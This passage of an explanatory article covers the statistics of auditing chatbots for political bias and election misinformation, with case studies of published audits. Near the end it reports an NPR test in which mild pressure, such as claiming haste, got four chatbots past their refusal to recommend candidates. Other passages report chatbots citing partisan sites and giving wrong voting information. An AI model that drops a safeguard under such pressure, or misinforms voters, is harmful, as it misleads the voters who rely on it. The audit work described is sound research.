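| Justify or satirise violence | 94% | 92% |

The headline is broader than this result. Most readers would not call Chile, Japan and Taiwan "Western", and half the targets were institutions or governments, not leaders. The gap appeared in only one kind of request, and it measures models' willingness to write criticism, not how they describe leaders when asked about them.

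The top row is based on about 3,900 answers. If they were independent, the 20-point gap would have a standard error of only about 1.3 points, but they concern just ten places. The Board's statistical model, which allowed for a different refusal rate for each place, estimated that the odds of a refusal (refusals divided by non-refusals) were 8.6 times as high for restrictive places, with an interval from 2.8 to 27. This odds ratio is larger than the ratio of the raw refusal rates, which is 2.4.

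A simpler check also uses the place as the unit. The five restrictive places ranked first to fourth and sixth by refusal rate, and Taiwan ranked fifth. There are 252 ways to choose five places out of ten, and only four would separate the groups at least this well in either direction, so the chance of such a ranking would be 1.6% if the laws had nothing to do with refusals. This is reasonably good evidence of an association among these ten places, but weaker evidence about countries in general, because the Board chose prominent examples by hand.

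The gap also varied between models. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% of the requests for flyers and limericks about permissive places and 59% of those about restrictive ones. GPT-5.2 refused 23% and 24% respectively, and Grok 4 Fast refused none. Some of the report's figures for individual models conflict. According to its text, Gemini 3 Flash never refused these requests, but a table lists a 25% refusal rate for Taiwan. The figures would agree if the table had swapped the labels of Google's and DeepSeek's models.

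When models did give opinions, they were less likely to recommend supporting restrictive governments than permissive ones. They were also more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones. But in 57% of those answers the model's reasoning mentioned risk, compared with 12% of the same answers about permissive places, so many of these answers may express concern for the user's safety.

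### Why a gap is not by itself bias

A model might refuse to write a flyer against the King of Thailand because its developer restricts such content, because it learned caution from its training text, or because the flyer could put someone in prison. The Board says it can't tell which of these causes apply. Some people would call the refusal unfair whatever its cause, because an Australian who may legally criticise the king gets less help than one who criticises the US president.

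Subjects' real records also differ. If the ethics board investigated Ellison for a year and cleared the neighbouring mayor within a week, fair summaries of their careers would mention Ellison's inquiry more often. A chatbot that mentioned both inquiries equally often might then be treating the two mayors unequally. The auditor therefore has to say what a fair chatbot would do before treating a gap as evidence of bias.

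The auditor can compare Ellison with many mayors who had similar inquiries, matched on city size, time in office, and how serious and recent the inquiry was. If nothing set her apart from 19 such mayors, she would still have the highest true claim rate of the 20 one time in 20. With only four comparison mayors, she would have the highest rate one time in five, so ranking first would be weak evidence that something sets her apart. The auditor shouldn't match on a characteristic whose effect is under study. For example, matching Ellison only with members of her own party would hide any bias against that party.

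The auditor can also compare the answers with an outside record. If 30% of news articles about Ellison and 23% of those about the other mayor mention an inquiry, the ratio is 1.3, the same as in the chatbot's answers. But the press coverage may itself be slanted, and the comparison doesn't show whether a chatbot should copy it.

Giving the model the same text about both mayors, as Elbouanani and colleagues did with their politicians, removes differences in the record, but they caution that their scores may partly reflect knowledge of the world rather than unfairness. Their method also measures how models classify a supplied sentence, so a chatbot could pass the test and still include more damaging facts about one mayor when it writes from scratch.

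### Comparing models on paired prompts

Pairing is easy when comparing models, because they can all answer the same prompts. Anthropic's test of political even-handedness also pairs the prompts themselves, with 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and nine types of task. One prompt in a pair might ask for an essay in favour of a policy and the other for an essay against it, and a grader judges whether the model treated the two requests equally. The unit of analysis is the pair, so the test produces 1,350 results from 2,700 answers.

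Those results aren't independent, because each topic has nine pairs on average. A model that avoids arguing one side of the abortion debate in an essay will probably avoid it in a speech too. If the intraclass correlation within topics were 0.2, the design effect would be 1 + 8 × 0.2, or 2.6, and the 1,350 pairs would give about as much precision as 520 independent ones. For a model that passes 95% of the pairs, the standard error would rise from 0.6 to 1.0 points.

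The scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic published without intervals, are therefore too close to rank the models. To compare them properly, an analyst would need each pair's result, and would then count the pairs that only one model passed and cluster them by topic.

Clustering could change the conclusion of another test in the same post. Anthropic wrote over 200 questions about the US midterms in three wordings each and checked whether the models searched the web before answering. Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 95% of the time. If the two models' results are not paired and all 600 prompts are independent, the gap is 2.1 standard errors, which is significant. If the three wordings of each question always led to the same behaviour, there would be only 200 independent results and the gap would be 1.2 standard errors, which is not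 significant.

### Comparing dates

An auditor can measure change by asking a chatbot the same questions at regular intervals, a design called a *panel*. In their 2024 election study, Cen and colleagues questioned 12 models almost daily from July to November, using 573 questions with 22 variations of each. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were all released before July 2024, so the answers are now a historical record, but the design is still useful.

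The researchers included some questions whose answers should not depend on the news and others whose answers might. If answers to the first kind change, the model or the surrounding system has probably changed. If only answers to the second kind change, events are a more likely explanation. For Ellison, the auditor could ask where she grew up as well as what she has done lately. The distinction is less clear for chatbots that search the web, because the pages they find about her childhood can change too. Developers may also adjust a system in response to events, as Cen and colleagues point out.

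They found both gradual drift and abrupt shifts. Some shifts coincided with updates the companies had announced, while others had no known explanation. The changes were often mild but persisted across many questions. An auditor who tested a model only once in July and once in November might have noticed a difference but could not have told whether it arose gradually or suddenly.

A fixed set of questions is best for measuring change, because differences between the questions cancel out. New questions each time give a better estimate of the average over the whole period. The table compares the two designs for 400 questions about Ellison asked in October and 400 asked in November, each answered once.

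| Questions | Standard error of the change | Standard error of the two-month average |
|---|---|---|
| Same 400 in both months | 2.1 points | 1.8 points |
| New 400 in November | 2.9 points | 1.5 points |

A fixed set of questions also goes out of date. Cen and colleagues note that theirs could not adapt to events, and voters in November may ask about a debate that nobody foresaw in July. An auditor can keep most of the questions, replace some each month, and measure change only on the ones kept.

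Sampling one day per month isn't enough to compare months, because answers can be unusual on a particular day. On the first day of Sielinski's nine-day study, nationalgeographic.com received 3.2% of Gemini's citations about bird feeders, with an interval from 2.4% to 4.2%. On the other eight days its share was close to zero. The interval covered chance variation among that day's answers but not the difference between that day and others. To compare October with November, the auditor should spread the questions over many days in each month and treat each day as a cluster.

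Comparing only neighbouring days can also miss slow drift. In the same bird-feeder data, site rankings on consecutive days had an average correlation of 0.87, but the rankings on the first and last days had a correlation of only 0.69. An audit that runs for months should therefore compare each new round with both the first round and the previous one.

The judge model also has to stay the same. If its developer updates it in November, the claim rate may jump even though the chatbot's answers haven't changed. The auditor can avoid this by saving every answer and using one version of the judge to code them all at the end, in random order and without dates.

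## Checking whether a published audit supports its conclusion

Most people see an audit as a headline, such as "Chatbot dwells on mayor's ethics inquiry", with a percentage and perhaps a sample size underneath. They can't rerun the audit, but they can look for the answers to six questions.

| Question | If the answer is missing |
|---|---|
| Which prompts, users and dates does the conclusion cover? | The result describes only the prompts that the auditor sent |
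| How many different prompts and users did the audit include? | The sample may be worth far less than its number of answers suggests |
| Did the auditor use the consumer app or the API? | The result may not describe what ordinary users read |
| How often did the people or models coding the answers make mistakes? | A low rate could consist mostly of false alarms |
| How wide is the interval, and does it allow for clusters? | Chance may explain small gaps and close rankings |
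| What did the auditor compare the result with, and when did they choose the comparison? | The reader can't call the figure high, biased or worse than another |

The number of prompts can matter more than anything else on the list. As calculated earlier, 400 answers about Ellison have a margin of error of about 4 points if each comes from a different prompt, but 56 points if they all come from the same one.

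Even a clearly described sample may not match the population a reader has in mind. For the Washington Post article *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) analysed more than 3,000 guides that six chatbots produced for addresses in every US county. In 48% of cases, the chatbots failed to say which congressional district the address was in. If every county counts equally, a county of a few hundred people has the same weight in this figure as Los Angeles County, so the rate for voters could be quite different.

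Checks like these need no new data. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), researchers re-examined seven claims and assumptions behind their own comparison of language models. Only one remained strongly supported, and they found every failure using data they already had.

### SparkToro's study of brand lists

In January 2026, Rand Fishkin of the marketing company SparkToro and Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe.ai, which tracks AI recommendations, published a study of how consistently chatbots recommend brands. About 600 volunteers ran 12 prompts through ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search a total of 2,961 times. Search Engine Journal reported that ChatGPT and Google each had less than a 1 in 100 chance of returning the same list of brands twice.

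The study provides good evidence about variation within a prompt. Each combination of prompt and chatbot had about 82 runs on average, enough to estimate how often a brand appears in that chatbot's answers to that prompt with a margin of error of at most 11 percentage points. *Study: AI Tools Give Wildly Inconsistent Brand Recommendations* (2026) concludes that this percentage is a meaningful measure even though the lists kept changing. The two findings are compatible because, if ten brands each appeared independently in 75% of answers, two answers would name exactly the same brands less than 1% of the time.

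The study provides much less evidence about a whole market, because it has only 12 prompts. Suppose a brand appears in 80% of answers to half of the questions shoppers ask and 20% of answers to the other half. A random sample of 12 questions would then have a margin of error of at least 17 points, no matter how many volunteers ran each one. That figure assumes all 12 questions concern the brand's market. If only one does, the auditor can't estimate how much the brand's visibility varies between questions.

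Using only twelve prompts also limits the finding that lists rarely repeat. Even if the researchers had drawn the prompts at random from all requests for recommendations, and the lists had varied for every prompt, up to 22% of those requests could still produce stable lists.

Reports on the study disagree about what the volunteers typed. Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time* describes 12 identical prompts, but according to communicateonline.me, volunteers could phrase them in their own words. If they did, the variation in the responses includes the effect of wording. Either way, it may also include differences between the volunteers' user accounts, so measuring chance alone would require repeating the same prompt from the same account.

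### NewsGuard's audit of partisan sites

On September 25, 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, published an audit of how often chatbots cite "pink slime" sites, which are partisan websites that look like independent local newspapers. Its analysts wrote questions based on recent coverage by 12 such sites, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. Seven chatbots gave 168 answers, of which 48.2% cited at least one of the sites, according to the results quoted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026).

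If the answers were independent, the margin of error would be 7.6 points. But every chatbot's rate is a multiple of 1/24, which suggests that all seven received the same 24 questions. A question based on a site's own article may well lead several chatbots to that article. The intraclass correlation within questions can't be calculated without the individual answers, but if we assume it is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 6 × 0.3, or 2.8. The margin then grows to about 12.6 points, giving an interval of 36% to 61%.

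The choice of questions limits the conclusion more than the margin of error does. The analysts wrote that chatbots cite these sites nearly half the time when people ask about candidates and issues that the sites have covered. Leaving that condition out of a headline makes the claim much broader. If only a tenth of election questions were about such subjects, and answers to the rest never cited the sites, the rate across all election answers would be about 5%.

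| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site | Share of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 13 | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 13 | 54.2% |
| Claude | 12 | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 10 | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 9 | 37.5% |
| Grok | 7 | 29.2% |

Each chatbot gave 24 answers, and Claude's rate is lower than Copilot's by only one answer. The gap between ChatGPT and Grok is significant at the ordinary 5% level, but picking the highest and lowest of seven chatbots means choosing from 21 possible pairs. The gap would not be significant in an unpaired test corrected for 21 comparisons. Results for each question would allow a paired test, which might well be more decisive.

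The chatbots cited left-leaning sites in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard's analysts warn that this gap may reflect left-leaning sites publishing more often. To test the chatbots for political bias, the analysts would need to compare sites with similar amounts of relevant coverage.

Only one of the 81 answers that cited a partisan site pointed out that the site was partisan. Those 81 answers are the natural denominator, but the rate is also about 1% of all 168. This is probably the audit's firmest result. A reader might still want to check NewsGuard's list of partisan sites, because the company decided which ones count and, as Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) notes, also sells labels that rate news sources.

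### The voting-logistics test and the access route

In autumn 2026 the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) tested what seven AI services told voters about 63 close races. Dewey Digital ran the test for IFPG, using the exact wording of Google's autocomplete suggestions as prompts. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or inaccurate, and judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. The error rate on voting questions was about 33% for Claude, 25% for Copilot and 10% for ChatGPT.

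Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because IFPG had done part of its research through an API. IFPG replied that it had found Claude's API and web answers comparable, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

The objection is reasonable because a consumer app adds several layers between the user and the model. The company can give the model hidden instructions to send voters to an official site. The app may also select which model answers, control when it searches the web, supply memories about the user, and filter the finished text. An API customer may get none of these layers, or different ones. For example, Anthropic told NPR that it had recently changed Claude's default instructions on its own site to improve answers to requests for voting advice. A tester who used the API without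 those instructions would not see the improvement.

Auditors may not be able to recreate a chat app's behaviour by adjusting the API's settings. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports a failed attempt to do this. It argues that outsiders who can't change one layer of the system at a time can't tell whether a new model, new instructions or something else caused a difference.

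Companies have raised this objection before. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that during the 2024 campaign, Meta and Google told reporters the web versions of their chatbots would best reflect their work on voter information. Anthropic said at the time that its election safeguards would reach the Claude chatbot first. The auditor therefore needs to check the app's answers, though the objection doesn't show that they are better.

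IFPG's comparison is the right kind of check, but its value depends on the number of questions. Suppose the testers asked Claude 50 questions by each route and a third of the answers were wrong in each case. If the answers were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from −18 to 18 points, so the web version could still be much more accurate. With 400 questions by each route, the interval would narrow to about 6.5 points either way.

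The access route matters more for Claude's ranking than for the overall finding. Suppose the seven services supplied equal shares of the October answers, and Claude's true error rate on the web was 10% instead of 33%. The overall rate would fall only from 13.9% to 10.6%, but Claude would go from the worst of the three named services to tied with ChatGPT.

Other missing details affect the 13.9% itself. IFPG's announcement gives 151,872 answers for the whole project but doesn't give the size of the October sample. The total averages about 344 answers per race and service, so it must include many repeated or closely related questions. The announcement also doesn't explain how the error rate treats refusals. In a comparison of English and Spanish, 14% of the English voting answers were refusals, errors or blanks. If the October sample had the same share and the testers counted them in the denominator,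 the error rate among the remaining answers would be 16%.

### What an audit should report

An auditor can answer most of a reader's questions in a short table. The entries below describe an invented audit of Ellison.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prompts and their source | 400 different questions from city residents, published in full |
| Weights | 60% biography, 30% policy, 10% controversies, estimated from 1,000 residents' questions |
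| Settings | Consumer app, new accounts, memory off, web search on |
| Model version and dates | The version named in the app, October 1 to 31 |
| Repeats | None |
| Refusals | 12 of 400, included in the denominator |
| Judge validation | Two people coded every answer separately and disagreed on nine |
| Interval | 18% to 26%, stratified, including uncertainty in the weights |
| Preregistered comparisons | One, with the neighbouring mayor, on the same questions |

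*Preregistering* a comparison means publishing it in a dated document before collecting the data, so that readers can tell a planned test from a difference the auditor noticed afterwards.

The version and dates are necessary but may not be enough to repeat an audit. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) warns that companies often update models without announcing it, so even a named model can change. Companies also withdraw models. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* reports that ten of the 15 models it studied were no longer available to query in August 2026. Auditors should therefore publish the answers as well as the prompts, after removing any personal information.

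If a model codes the answers, it needs its own entry. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format for model judges, calls for the judge's version, access date, sampling settings and final prompts. The paper notes that some studies identify their model only as "ChatGPT".

The size of the validation sample matters too. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested six models on election questions in ten states. A model coded 600 answers to leading questions about disputed claims, and analysts checked 5% of them, or about 30. They put the coder's accuracy between 92% and 100%, but even 30 correct codes out of 30 would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 10%. In the study's results, no model affirmed a misleading claim in more than 4% of its English answers, or two out of 50. If the coder had missed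 two more such answers from a model at 4%, that model's true rate would be 8%.

NIST, the US standards agency, released an initial public draft of its guidance, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2), on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31. The final text may differ. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guidance as voluntary, with three parts: defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

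Most items in the Ellison table fit into one of these parts, but the NIST draft covers only automated benchmarks and is mainly for technical staff. An audit that recruits residents or tests real people's accounts needs additional rules for sampling and privacy. NIST expects to produce guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later.

Medical research is further ahead, with many journals requiring authors to follow reporting guidelines, according to *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026). One such guideline, TRIPOD-LLM, is designed for language models. The primer also recommends using these checklists when designing a study. That suits auditors of chatbots, who can't add a missing access date or preregister a comparison after the results are in.

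### What a small audit can afford

Filling in the table takes an hour or two if the auditor kept notes, but the work behind it can take much longer. At two minutes per answer, two people coding 400 answers each need about 13 hours apiece. Testing the consumer app can also mean typing prompts by hand. De la Fuente and colleagues did this for Meta's chatbot because Meta offered no comparable API, and used APIs for the other five models. They warn that Meta's results are therefore not directly comparable with the rest.

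Every auditor should disclose their methods, but a large sample should be required only for claims about rates, rankings or small differences. Requiring hundreds of prompts and a validated judge for every audit would exclude many local newspapers and small charities, and would delay findings that voters need before an election. It would also leave more of the measurement to the AI companies, which have the most data but don't always report it fully (OpenAI's estimate of political bias in its traffic came without a sample size or interval). Shared monitoring could further reduce the cost of auditing. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) argues that policymakers and the public need it to understand how AI affects politics.

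A few answers are enough to show that a model can do something. NPR asked ChatGPT about competitive House races, and about half the answers in its test, 19 in all, cited a network of sites that look like local news. One of the sites, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had 16 stories, all about the same Democratic candidate, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026). The test is too small to measure how often voters see such citations, but the reporters could show readers the site, the question that led to it and the candidate it promoted.

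One counterexample can also disprove a claim that a safeguard always works. In another NPR test, five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates in New York. After two or three prompts, including a claim that the user was in a hurry, four produced lists of candidates for a liberal and a conservative voter.

OpenAI objected that the test was designed to elicit this response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) supports the point about ordinary use, at least for Claude. Users asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of its US conversations. This is a good reason not to treat NPR's result as a rate, but the refusals still failed under mild pressure.

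A small audit can also detect a large difference. De la Fuente and colleagues asked each model 150 ordinary voting questions in English and the same 150 in Spanish, once each. Across the six models, 71% of the English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish ones. Seven of the questions recurred in all ten states, so there were only 87 distinct questions. Even if we count all the answers to each distinct question in one language as a single observation, the 16-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, which is significant at the 5% level. The researchers chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or controversies, so the gap may be different elsewhere. But it is good evidence that these models gave Spanish speakers worse answers about those states in June 2026.
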